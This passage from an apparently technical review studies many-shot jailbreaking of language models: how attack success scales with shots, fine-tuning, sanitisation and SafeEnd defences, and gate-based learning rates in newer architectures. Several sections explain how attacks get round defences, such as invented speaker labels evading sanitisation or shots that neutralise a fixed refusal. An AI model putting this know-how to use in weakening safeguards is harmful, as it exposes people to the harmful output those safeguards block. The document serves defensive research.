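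Training aimed directly at the attack gave the same result. The researchers built prompts with one to ten shots, mixing harmful and harmless questions with harmful and harmless answers, and trained the model to end each prompt with a good reply. They then tested the model with up to 30 shots. Harmful answers started out less likely, but additional harmful shots raised their probability about as fast as before. Reinforcement learning on attacks of up to ten shots, which they tried on a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, also did not change how fast the probability rose.

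After enough supervised training, adding examples of good answers to the prompt no longer made good answers more likely. This may be because the model already gave such answers and had little left to learn from the examples. Examples of harmful answers, however, still made harmful answers more likely.

A higher intercept may be enough to protect a model with a short context window. But Anil and colleagues lowered the intercept again by adding a second type of jailbreak to each shot, which made the attack more successful at every length they tried. They concluded that a lasting defence would have to reduce the slope or raise the floor F, but their training had not significantly changed the floor either.

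Changing the prompt had mixed results. Against a 205-shot attack on the deception category, putting examples of refusals at the start cut the success rate only from 61% to 54%. Putting plain-language warnings before and after the attack cut it to 2%. Anil and colleagues did not measure whether the warnings made the model worse in ordinary use, and the lower success rate does not show whether the model learned any less from the shots.

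### The prior and the efficiency coefficient

Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about safety training with a formula that names the starting point and the learning speed separately. In its simplest form, the model weighs two hypotheses about the source of the examples. The hypothesis that matches them has prior probability ρ₊ and gives each example a probability P₊. The alternative has prior ρ₋ and gives each example the lower probability P₋. After n shots, the probability of another matching example is

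p = (ρ₊·P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋·P₋^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₊·P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋·P₋^(Kn))

The *efficiency coefficient* K allows for the fact that examples differ in length and in how much they reveal. If K is 0.1, ten shots count as one full Bayesian update. Dividing the two terms in the denominator gives the odds between the hypotheses, and taking the logarithm gives the familiar sum of a starting point and the evidence from the shots:

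log odds = ln(ρ₊/ρ₋) + K·n·ln(P₊/P₋)

If the starting point is −6, P₊ = 0.9, P₋ = 0.1 and K = 0.1, each shot adds 0.22, so the two hypotheses become equally likely after about 27 shots. Lowering the starting point to −9 delays this to about 41 shots, and halving K instead delays it to about 55.

Arora and colleagues had trained their small models on artificial text from five sources. They then fine-tuned the models on one source and tried to bring back the other four with examples. A little fine-tuning sharply changed the priors but barely changed what the models had learned about each source. More fine-tuning weakened that knowledge too, though larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, affected the knowledge more strongly but also damaged performance on the source it was meant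 to favour. In these small models, at least, whether training changed only the priors depended on its amount and type.

Arora and colleagues then compared two released versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, trained only to continue text, and the Instruct version, which Meta further trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The tests included three personality traits and harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing attacks. The Instruct version had a lower prior for all these behaviours. With enough shots, however, its estimated belief in the harmful task still rose and levelled off near certainty. They concluded that alignment training had made harmful behaviour less probable at the start but no harder to learn from the prompt. They suggest that Meta's instruction training may have been too small, compared with the original training, to change more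 than the prior.

This interpretation depends on the formula, and others fit about as well. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion weights, its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law. Anil and colleagues found much the same pattern in different models with a different equation, which gives the conclusion some support.

### Why the slope is not the update rate

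The slope s measures something different from γ, the update rate in the belief equation of Bigelow and colleagues.

One difference is that Bigelow and colleagues scored the probability of a one-word answer, while Anil and colleagues, for requests with long answers, added up the loss over every token of one particular answer. Those totals ran into the hundreds. If a model's log odds of complying were −6, that would add only about 6 to the total. Most of the rest arises because a harmful answer could be worded in many other ways. With more shots, a model can also learn their length and style, which lowers the loss even if the model is no more likely to comply.

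The slope and γ differ even for yes/no questions, where wording hardly matters. If L is the log odds of the harmful answer, the loss on that answer is ln(1 + e^(−L)). The table applies this formula to the earlier illustrative constants (a starting point of −6, γ = 1 and a discount of 0.5), then changes one constant at a time.

| | Original constants | Starting point lowered to −9 | γ halved to 0.5 |
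|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after 4 shots | 4.02 | 7.00 | 5.01 |
| Loss after 16 shots | 2.13 | 5.01 | 4.02 |
| Loss after 64 shots | 0.13 | 1.31 | 2.13 |
| Slope s between 4 and 16 shots | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Slope s between 16 and 64 shots | 2.03 | 0.97 | 0.46 |

Lowering the starting point roughly halves the slope, although each shot still adds the same amount to the log odds. A researcher who treated s as the update rate would wrongly conclude that the model was learning more slowly. The slope also steepens as shots accumulate, so the belief equation does not give a straight line on these axes.

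An unchanged slope can also be mistaken for an unchanged γ. Training that raises the intercept without changing the slope multiplies every loss by the same factor. While the behaviour is unlikely, the loss is nearly equal to −L, so multiplying it by 1.5 would require a starting point of −9 and a γ of 1.5 in the belief equation. The parallel lines that Anil and colleagues found are therefore good evidence that training did not weaken the learning, but they don't show that γ stayed constant, and for yes/no answers it may even have risen.

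The descriptions differ more for very long prompts. In the belief equation, the probability of the behaviour approaches 1, and the loss eventually falls faster than any power law. Under a power law with a positive floor F, the probability of an answer can't rise much above e^(−F). In the formula of Arora and colleagues, p also has a limit, P₊. Before that limit, the formula gives every shot equal weight, whereas the belief equation discounts later ones, so K ln(P₊/P₋) corresponds to γ only when the discount is zero.

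### Training on longer attacks

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that fine-tuning could flatten the slope. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model in which Arora and colleagues had found only a lower prior, and trained all its weights on about 4,000 examples.

The attack examples had between 8 and 49 shots for harmful requests and between 8 and 65 for insults. Each ended with a recovery, where the assistant refused the harmful request or answered the innocent question politely. Training targeted only this last reply, so it never rewarded the model for producing the bad answers. The rest of the data was ordinary conversations and a small set of number-sequence puzzles, which Ackerman and Panickssery included to preserve in-context learning.

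They combined this training with *input sanitisation*. A company that hosts a model can remove the special markers for user and assistant messages from any text a user submits. An attacker can still write an invented conversation, but has to use other labels for the speakers. Half of the attack examples in the training used the real markers and half used invented labels.

The tests used up to 48 shots, with 100 final requests in each set. Two other language models judged whether the replies were appropriate. The table shows the share of replies that one of these judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged appropriate at 48 shots.

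| Test set | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Original model with sanitisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as the training data | 56% | 98% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 71% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 79% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 100% | 27% |

The fine-tuned model did well on requests from two sources that were not in its training data. Sanitisation alone stopped nearly all harmful answers but failed against insults, where the second judge accepted only 46% of the replies.

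The loss curves are more informative about learning. On insults, the line fell by 0.013 per unit of log shots before training and rose by 0.001 afterwards. On the second and third sets of harmful requests, it also rose slightly after training, so extra harmful shots made the harmful answer a little less likely. A lower starting point can flatten a line, as the calculation above shows, but it can't reverse the line's direction while γ is positive, so the training must have changed how the model responded to the shots.

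On the set that shared a source with the training data, the line still fell, by 0.011 per unit. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the fine-tuned model would begin to give harmful answers on this set at about 256 shots, or around 32,000 tokens. That is four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. On this set, the training may only have moved the tipping point beyond the range of the tests.

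### The cost to useful learning

Ackerman and Panickssery checked whether the fine-tuned model, which had stopped following harmful examples, could still learn a harmless task from its prompt. Each example paired a row of sixteen ones and zeros with a row of the words "evens" and "odds", and the prompt contained no instructions. The original model improved as the number of examples grew from 1 to 64, and the fine-tuned model did essentially as well.

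That is encouraging, because Anil and colleagues had worried that one mechanism served both kinds of learning. However, the training had included number puzzles, and a puzzle with digits looks nothing like a series of harmful conversations. A harder test would use examples that resemble an attack but have a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a model to label abusive messages or to play an unpleasant character in a story.

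Fine-tuning had little effect on the model's general ability. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious, and it scored 7.73 out of 10 on a test of open-ended conversation, compared with 7.85 before, a difference well within chance. In side-by-side comparisons of long, harmless conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's replies. In one set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the original model's reply in 52% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 23%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to a change of style, and expect more varied training conversations to reduce it.

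They had also tried activation steering to help the model distinguish its own words from text supplied by a user, so that it would not treat the invented assistant as itself. They tested a vector from earlier work on how the model recognises its own writing, and two more built by contrasting the user and assistant roles. At every layer and strength they tried, the steering was either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to disrupt ordinary in-context processing as well. Adding vectors during fine-tuning, including vectors learned during training, did not reliably improve on fine-tuning alone. These experiments covered only one small model and vectors for authorship, so they do not show how a vector for refusal would perform.

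Another variation did flatten the lines further. Ackerman and Panickssery trained the model to predict the invented assistant's harmful messages as well as the final recovery, hoping it would learn to tell the invented assistant from the real one. The model still did well on the safety tests, but they abandoned the method because the model might have been learning the harmful behaviour.

### Why the two studies disagree

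Ackerman and Panickssery believe that the invented speaker labels in their training data explain why their fine-tuning changed the slope and that of Anil and colleagues did not. They write that without examples with these labels, the fine-tuned model does not generalise beyond its training set. This is plausible because a model that sees only the standard markers may learn to resist one exact format, while varied labels push it to recognise the attack by its content.

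Attack length is another possible explanation. Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 shots and tested on up to 30, so many of the lengths they tested were longer than any in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 shots and tested on up to 48. Their training covered nearly every length in the test, so the model may have learned to give a good final reply at those lengths while still tending to follow the pattern in longer prompts. Because the training combined long attacks with invented labels, the main results are consistent with either explanation. Training with invented labels on at most 10 shots and testing on 48 would help distinguish them, as would testing the existing model on several hundred shots.

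Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the line might start to fall again beyond 48 shots. They think this is unlikely, partly because Anil and colleagues saw no change in slope into the hundreds of shots. But those measurements came from models that had not been trained on long attacks, so we can learn little from them about how many shots such training protects against.

The studies also disagree about whether invented labels work as a defence. In Anil and colleagues' tests, changing the speaker labels moved the intercept but not the slope, and if anything helped the attacker. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their 8-billion-weight model was too weak to follow the unfamiliar labels. Anil and colleagues have evidence that a stronger model can follow them. When they replaced the labels with words such as "banana" and "orange", the model's internal activations matched those for the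 real user and assistant labels within a few exchanges. Sanitisation may therefore protect less as models improve at in-context learning.

### Current models

Many-shot attacks still worked on some widely used models in 2026. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested 256-shot prompts on two collections of harmful requests and reported average attack success rates of 68.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Two large open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.5, each gave harmful answers in 2.5% of cases, compared with 28% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Larger models had been easier to attack within the Claude 2.0 family, but that pattern does not hold across developers, whose safety training differs.

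These rates come from a single number of shots, so we can't tell from them whether the resistant models have a low starting point, a flat slope or some protection outside the model. A filter that blocks suspicious prompts, for instance, can stop an attack without changing what the model would learn from the prompt.

Developers' own reports on newer models contain little about this attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests on the model without its deployment filters. One test used a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models, half of them from an attacker that wasn't used to produce training data. Another used attackers that adapted to the model's replies over several turns. GPT-6 Astra resisted both better than earlier models, but the card's jailbreak section gives no results by number of shots. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused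 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic also relies on classifiers, separate systems that detect and block dangerous requests. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, and accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless requests. With classifiers, safety depends less on limiting the model's in-context learning, but some users are wrongly blocked. Anyone whose prompt passes the classifiers, including an attacker, can use the model's full ability to learn from examples.

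## Learning-rate-like signals inside the model

The update rate γ comes from fitting an equation to a model's answers, so it does not identify what in the network sets the speed of learning. If an internal quantity sets that speed, a developer could turn it down while the model reads untrusted text, without retraining. The obvious candidate is a *learning rate*, the number that multiplies each step of gradient descent in ordinary training. A model with fixed weights has no learning rate in that sense, but some designs contain a close equivalent.

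### One gradient step written as attention

The simplest case is a model that predicts y from x as w·x and starts with w = 0. The prompt supplies shots (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the squared error on them is

E(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient of E is Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, which at w = 0 reduces to −Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η (eta) subtracts η times the gradient, so the new weights are w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. For a query x_q, the model now predicts

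prediction = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q)

*Linear attention* is attention without the softmax. Its output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. If the keys are the xᵢ, the values are ηyᵢ and the query is x_q, the output equals the prediction above. The layer therefore gives the same prediction as a model that has taken one training step, although no weight has changed.

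Suppose the shots are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule y = 2x, and the query is 1. The sum is 2·1 + 4·2 = 10. With η = 0.1 the prediction is 1.0, half of the correct answer. With η = 0.2 it is 2.0, which is correct, and with η = 0.4 it overshoots to 4.0. With further steps at η = 0.4, the prediction would keep alternating between 0 and 4.0. At η = 0.1, further steps give 1.5, then 1.75, and approach 2.

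In this model η is a true update rate, because halving it halves the effect of every shot. Von Oswald and colleagues place it in the layer's projection matrix, which scales what the attention head adds to the running vector. Training sets its value. When they trained such a layer on many regression problems, η settled at the step size that reduced the error most on average. The rate therefore suits the training problems as a whole and is not adjusted for each prompt.

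Their version of the error also divides by the number of shots, which turns the sum into an average. If the prompt repeats both shots, making four in all, the prediction at η = 0.2 doubles from 2.0 to 4.0 with the sum but doesn't change with the average. Ordinary softmax attention behaves like an average, since its weights always add up to one. With the same keys, values yᵢ and no scaling, a softmax head would give the two shots weights of 0.27 and 0.73 and output 3.46, however often the prompt repeated the pair. No single number in that head does what η does. The closest adjustable setting is the attention temperature, which controls how sharply a head concentrates its weights.

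### Evidence from pretrained models

At about the same time, Akyürek and colleagues built a different construction, in which several transformer layers together carry out one gradient step, using one example at a time. Both constructions show that a transformer *can* run gradient descent on regression problems. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2023) made the bolder claim that GPT-style models trained only on text learn from examples in the prompt much as they would if a developer fine-tuned them on those examples.

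Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, re-examined that claim on the same 1.3-billion-weight models and classification tasks. One of the measures compares how each attention layer's output changes when examples are put in the prompt with how it changes when the model is fine-tuned on them. A score of 1 means the two changes point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Dai and colleagues had rescaled the output vectors before subtracting them, and Deutch and colleagues showed that this alone could give two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25.

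Without the rescaling, the pretrained models scored between 0.04 and 0.17 on five tasks. Models with random weights, which cannot learn in context, scored between 0.04 and 0.18 and did at least as well on four of the five. On a second measure, based on changes in attention weights, the pretrained models scored higher on three tasks and the untrained ones scored slightly higher on two. Similarity can't explain in-context learning if it also appears in models that can't learn in context.

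Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model reads examples, what happens in a layer depends only on the layers below it, whereas in gradient descent the change to a layer's weights also depends on the layers above it, through the error at the output. They tried a variant of gradient descent that trains each layer using only information available at that layer. The average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the second, but the scores remain low.

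*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) raises other kinds of objections to the construction of von Oswald and colleagues. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, the construction's key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, but LLaMA-7B's actual matrices have far fewer values near zero. The construction also requires dividing the step size by the number of shots, and it doesn't explain how the model would obtain that number.

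Their strongest evidence concerns the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order. Shen and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with eight examples from a news-classification task in ten different orders and recorded how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even when the fine-tuning method processed examples one after another and so could depend on order. Prompting and fine-tuning also favoured different words in the output. However, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes over the examples, whereas the theory assumes a single small step. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

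In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) added real gradient steps while models read whole books, updating some of their weights after every 128 tokens. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with ordinary softmax attention, had an average loss of 3.093 per token when it could see only the last 2,000 tokens. Giving it 32,000 tokens of context lowered the loss only to 3.091, while keeping the short window and adding the gradient steps lowered it to 2.922. If reading a long context were equivalent to training on it, the longer context should have provided much of this gain.

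Conversely, when Saka shortened the context on eight long-document tests, accuracy fell by between 6 and 50 points, and training on the full document first recovered none of the loss. Saka interprets the results to mean that attention copies specific content while gradient steps adjust the model to the document's style and vocabulary. The results are direct evidence that the two processes can extract different things from the same text, but they do not settle how a model learns from shots, because books are not lists of worked examples.

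### Context as a change of weights

The result of Dherin and colleagues avoids most of these objections because it makes no claim about which algorithm the model runs. It concerns the feed-forward part of a transformer block, which starts by multiplying the attention output by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for some query token without the context, and a + δ the output with it. Then the following change to W has exactly the same effect as the context:

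ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying W + ΔW by a gives Wa + Wδ, the same result as multiplying W by a + δ. With single numbers in place of the matrix and vectors, if W = 5, a = 2 and δ = 1, the context raises the result from 10 to 15. The formula gives ΔW = 2.5, so the updated weight is 7.5, and 7.5 times 2 is also 15.

The matrix ΔW has *rank one*, meaning it is one column vector multiplied by one row vector. It is a very limited edit, which does not change W's output for any input at right angles to a. Dherin and colleagues confirmed the equivalence numerically in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the outputs agreed to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the mathematics to blocks like those in Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models.

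Adding the context one token at a time turns ΔW into a series of small changes, and Dherin and colleagues show that each has the form of a gradient step with learning rate 1/‖a‖². This learning rate is not a usable control, because, as they acknowledge, any series of additions can be written as gradient steps on a suitably chosen error function. Doubling the learning rate and halving the error function would leave the changes the same. The size of each change depends on how far the new token moves the attention output, so a developer who wanted smaller changes would have to intervene in the attention.

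The weight change also differs for every query token, so no single edit to W can exactly replace the context. Dherin and colleagues found an approximate replacement for a single-layer network by averaging over up to 100 queries. In their regression experiments, the changes shrank smoothly as the context grew. This resembles the discount on later shots in the belief equation, though they did not test a model trained on language. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) also leaves such models to future work.

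### Layers that compute a learning rate

In some newer designs, the learning rate is an actual number that the model calculates for each token. Standard attention keeps the key and value of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the prompt. Linear attention can instead keep a single fixed-size matrix M. For each new token, the model adds the product vkᵀ of the token's value and key to M. It retrieves information for a later token by multiplying M by that token's query. The matrix acts as a set of temporary weights that the model updates as it processes the prompt.

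Simple addition eventually overloads M, because the layer never removes anything. The *delta rule*, which dates from 1960, corrects errors instead. The layer looks up what M currently returns for the new key, compares it with the new value, and writes only part of the difference:

M ← M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ

This is one step of gradient descent on the error ½‖Mk − v‖², with β (beta) as the learning rate. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, call β the "writing strength". The layer computes β from the current token, normally as a number between 0 and 1. When β is 0, the layer ignores the token, and when β is 1, it replaces the old value completely.

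Suppose the prompt repeats one association, the key has length 1, the correct value is 1 and M starts at zero. After n repetitions, the memory returns 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ. With β = 0.1, it takes seven repetitions to pass halfway, while with β = 0.5, one repetition reaches exactly halfway. The output approaches 1 in both cases, so a lower β slows learning without changing the value it approaches.

That equality disappears once the layer can forget. Yang and colleagues add a decay gate, written here as g, which multiplies the whole memory by a number between 0 and 1 before each new write:

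M ← gM + β(v − gMk)kᵀ

With decay, the value the memory returns approaches β / (1 − g(1 − β)) as repetitions increase. The table shows the value after different numbers of repetitions. A decay gate of 0.9 at every step decays the memory faster than a trained model normally would, but it makes the effect easy to see.

| Repetitions | β = 0.1, no decay | β = 0.5, no decay | β = 0.1, g = 0.9 | β = 0.5, g = 0.9 |
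|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

With decay, lowering β slows learning and also limits how much the memory can learn, because each write has to make up for what the memory has just lost. This would limit both long attacks and useful learning. Corrections would also take longer. Even without decay, a fully learned harmful association takes seven contrary examples to fall below half its strength at β = 0.1, while one example brings it exactly to half at β = 0.5.

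Halving β throughout a model would not necessarily halve γ, because the value in one memory is not the log odds of a behaviour. Many layers contribute to an answer, and later layers could amplify a weak signal.

Yang and colleagues tested how forgetting affects retrieval by training models with 1.3 billion weights and hiding a fact in a long text. When the surrounding text was repetitive and 8,000 tokens long, a model with the delta rule and no decay retrieved the fact 98.8% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a model with both the delta rule and decay. Mamba2, which has decay but no error correction, retrieved it 30.4% of the time. When the surrounding text came from real essays and was 4,000 tokens long, the model without decay dropped to 18.6%, while the model with both reached 92.2%. Decay can remove information that a later question needs, but it also removes irrelevant information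 that would interfere with retrieval.

In this design β controls both erasing and writing, so lowering it to reduce writing would also make old content harder to remove. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) gives the two operations separate gates, which in principle would let a model write little from an untrusted passage while keeping its full ability to erase.

### Surprise and forgetting in Titans

Test-time-training layers extend the idea by making the memory a small model that takes gradient steps on its own error as tokens arrive. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, build on that work with a memory that can be a neural network of several layers. For each token, the memory tries to predict the value from the key. The gradient of its squared error measures what they call *surprise*. A large gradient means that the token does not fit what the memory has stored. Three gates determine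 what happens next:

S ← c·S − θ·(gradient of the error)

M ← (1 − f)·M + S

Here θ is the step size, equivalent to β, c sets how much surprise carries over from earlier tokens, and f sets how much of the memory the model erases. (The paper uses other letters for c and f.) An important event may make only its first few tokens surprising, so the carry-over lets the model keep writing to the memory for a while afterwards. All three gates depend on the current token, so the model can lower c to reduce the carry-over when the subject changes, or set f close to 1 to clear the memory.

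Under a rule based on surprise, the first harmful exchanges in a many-shot attack would produce large errors and strong writes to memory. If later exchanges followed the same pattern, the memory would already predict them and would write less. Each additional shot would then have less effect, as in the belief equation, but an attacker could keep surprise high by varying the examples. Such a rule also cannot distinguish harmful novelty from useful novelty, such as a user's unfamiliar format.

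Developers can at least observe these gates directly. *Decision Titan* (2026), which adapts Titans to reinforcement learning, plots how strongly the model writes to memory, how much it forgets and how much surprise it carries over at each step of a maze run. A similar plot for a language model would show how strongly it wrote to memory as it read each part of a prompt.

Explicit learning rates are no longer found only in small research models. Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models use gated delta-rule layers, which have such rates, in three of every four blocks. In Saka's experiment, the added gradient steps reduced the loss by less than 1% in both series, compared with 5 to 8% in models with softmax attention. For two models of about the same size, the reduction was 8% in Qwen3-4B and 0.5% in Qwen3.5-4B. Saka concludes that the delta-rule layers already do the adapting that a gradient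 step would add. The models were trained separately, so other differences between them may contribute, but the result is what the theory predicts.

These are all tests of capability. Yang and colleagues evaluated their gates on language modelling, reasoning and retrieval, and Behrouz and colleagues added genomics and forecasting. Neither group tried to make a model safer by changing a gate. A researcher could test this fairly simply on one of the Qwen hybrids by multiplying β by a constant below 1 while the model reads a user's text, then measuring the log odds of harmful and harmless behaviours as the number of shots grows.

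Two difficulties are easy to foresee. One block in four still uses softmax attention, which could let the harmful examples influence the answer even if the other blocks wrote nothing. Training also adjusted the rest of the network to the usual values of β, so a large change to β might damage the model's understanding of the whole passage along with its learning from the shots.

### SafeEnd and the idea of implicit fine-tuning

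The comparison with gradient descent has inspired one defence for ordinary models. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) regard many-shot jailbreaking as temporary fine-tuning on harmful data. They argue that each harmful shot acts like a training step away from refusal, and that a good example should act like a step back. Their method, SafeEnd, appends one fixed exchange to every prompt, in which a user asks how to get past a system's security checks and the assistant apologises, declines and recommends following the security guidelines.

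The first analysis projected the final-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a fixed harmful request onto two dimensions that separate harmful from benign prompts. With one harmful shot before it, the request was among the harmful prompts. As the number of shots rose to 16, it moved step by step to the benign side. This agrees with the idea that shots act like accumulating training steps, but the result would look much the same if the model were gradually inferring that it was playing an assistant that always complies.

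The defence worked very well. The table gives attack success rates for many-shot jailbreaking at 32 shots on HarmBench requests, as judged by an automated classifier.

| Model | No defence | With SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

On the Llama model, two defences that retrain the weights left attack success rates of 25% and 28%, and an earlier method that inserts ten safety examples left 55%. In a longer test on four models, SafeEnd's rates stayed at or below 4.2% up to 256 shots. The effect on ordinary use was small. Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 78.1 to 77.8, and it refused 9.2% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, up from 9.0%.

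The undefended rates in the table are uncertain because Chen and colleagues report them inconsistently. They give 63.5% as Llama's rate at 32 shots in their main results, but elsewhere describe it as the peak, at 64 shots. For Qwen, they give the 32-shot rate as 39.5% in one place and 22.0% in another. Even the lower figure is far above the rate with SafeEnd, so the defence clearly had a large effect, though its exact size at 32 shots is in doubt.

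The most informative test varied where the refusal appeared in the prompt. It covered many-shot jailbreaking and Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation.

| Position of the refusal (Llama, HarmBench) | Many-shot jailbreaking | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Start of the context | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Middle of the attack | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| End, after the attacker's request | 4.2% | 0.0% |

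### Does the explanation fit?

Chen and colleagues explain the result with an equation in which the harmful shots shift the activation of the attacker's request in one direction and the refusal shifts it back. But SafeEnd places the refusal after the request, and the causal rule prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so the activations at the request are identical with and without SafeEnd. The refusal can change only what the model computes afterwards, including at the last token, where the reply begins. The explanation can therefore work only if it describes the activation at that last token.

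The position test is also a problem for the derivation, which treats every example as a small step calculated from the original weights and adds the steps together. The order of the steps doesn't change their sum, so one refusal should help equally at the start, middle or end of the prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest that a refusal produces an unusually large step because safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region of activation space. But they don't measure refusal steps or ordinary steps, and a refusal's step would be just as large at the start of the prompt.

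When updates are applied in sequence and each corrects the current error, the result can depend on their order. In a delta-rule memory with β = 0.5, a refusal stored under the same key after 32 harmful examples would halve what the memory returns, while a refusal stored before them would have almost no effect. That matches the pattern in the table better than a sum does. But it requires large steps, and the derivation holds only for small ones. Llama also has no delta-rule layers, so this would be only an analogy.

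The equation also averages over the shots. It comes from Sharma and Trivedi's work on COLD-Steer, where it describes the effect of a real gradient step on a model's activations. Chen and colleagues reuse it to describe the effect of reading examples. If N harmful shots each push with the same strength in the same direction, their average is the same for 1 shot as for 256. The equation therefore does not predict the fact it was meant to explain, that the attack grows stronger with more shots. Replacing the average with a sum would fix this, but then a single refusal would have to outweigh 32 harmful steps in one test and 256 in another, yet SafeEnd worked about equally well in both.

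A simpler explanation is that the refusal is the last thing the model reads before it replies, and models often give recent text extra weight. Chen and colleagues themselves attribute part of the effect to placing the example immediately before generation. Anil and colleagues had seen something similar in Claude 2.0, where refusals at the start of a long attack barely helped, but warnings before and after the attack nearly stopped it. Using recency as a defence does not require the theory of implicit fine-tuning.

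In this layout, the attacker's request goes unanswered and the assistant then refuses a different request. The model might therefore continue from the most recent exchange and never return to the attacker's request, which a judge would count as a successful defence. The scores on ordinary tasks are evidence against this explanation. The model still solved mathematics problems when the same exchange came after them, so it must have been able to look back past the refusal to the real question. It remains plausible that a recent refusal makes the model more likely to refuse when the pending request is also harmful.

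Some simple controls would help to separate these accounts. One is to put the refusal directly before the attacker's request, a position that Chen and colleagues did not test. Their explanation predicts a strong effect there, because the refusal could change the activations at the request. Another is to end the prompt with a harmless question and a helpful answer. If attacks still failed, the interruption would matter more than the refusal. Repeating the attacker's request after the refusal would show whether the refusal still protects the model when it no longer comes last in the prompt.

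An attacker who knows the fixed text could also use in-context learning to weaken its effect. The invented conversation could include the same refusal after every harmful request, followed by an answer that complies anyway. The model would then have many examples in which that refusal makes no difference. Chen and colleagues did not test this attack, and they list more adaptive attackers as a subject for future work.

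## Changing how much attention the examples receive

SafeEnd leaves the attacker's shots unchanged and adds a refusal after them. A developer can also try to reduce the shots' influence directly, because everything a model learns from them has to reach the answer through attention. If the attention heads passed on less information from the shots, each shot might affect the answer less, without any retraining or change to the text.

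### Three kinds of intervention

Attention heads turn a score sⱼ for each token into a weight wⱼ by softmax. *Span reweighting* multiplies the exponentiated scores of chosen tokens by a factor m before softmax divides by the total:

wⱼ = mⱼ·exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ mᵢ·exp(sᵢ)

Applying a factor m above 1 to an instruction raises its share of the attention, and applying a factor below 1 to the examples lowers their share. Multiplying by m is the same as adding ln m to the score, and researchers call the added number a boost or bias, B.

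*Temperature scaling* divides every score by the same number T:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ/T) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/T)

Setting T below 1 widens the gaps between scores, so the head puts more of its attention on the highest-scoring tokens, while setting T above 1 spreads its attention more evenly.

*Head scaling* leaves the weights alone and multiplies a head's whole output h by a constant c:

h ← c·h

Setting c to zero removes the head, which researchers call *ablation*.

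Suppose an instruction is a single token with a score of 2, and each shot is a single token with a score of 1. The table gives the instruction's share of one head's attention.

| Shots | No change | Boost of 2 | Boost of 4.6 | Temperature of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 83% | 99% | 65% |
| 16 | 15% | 56% | 94% | 32% |
| 64 | 4% | 24% | 81% | 10% |
| 256 | 1% | 7% | 51% | 3% |

A boost of 2 multiplies the instruction's weight by 7.4, so an attacker needs 7.4 times as many shots to reduce its share to the same level. The share falls to 15% at 16 shots without the boost and at 118 shots with it. To hold the share steady, the boost would have to grow with the logarithm of the number of shots.

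### Attention slipping

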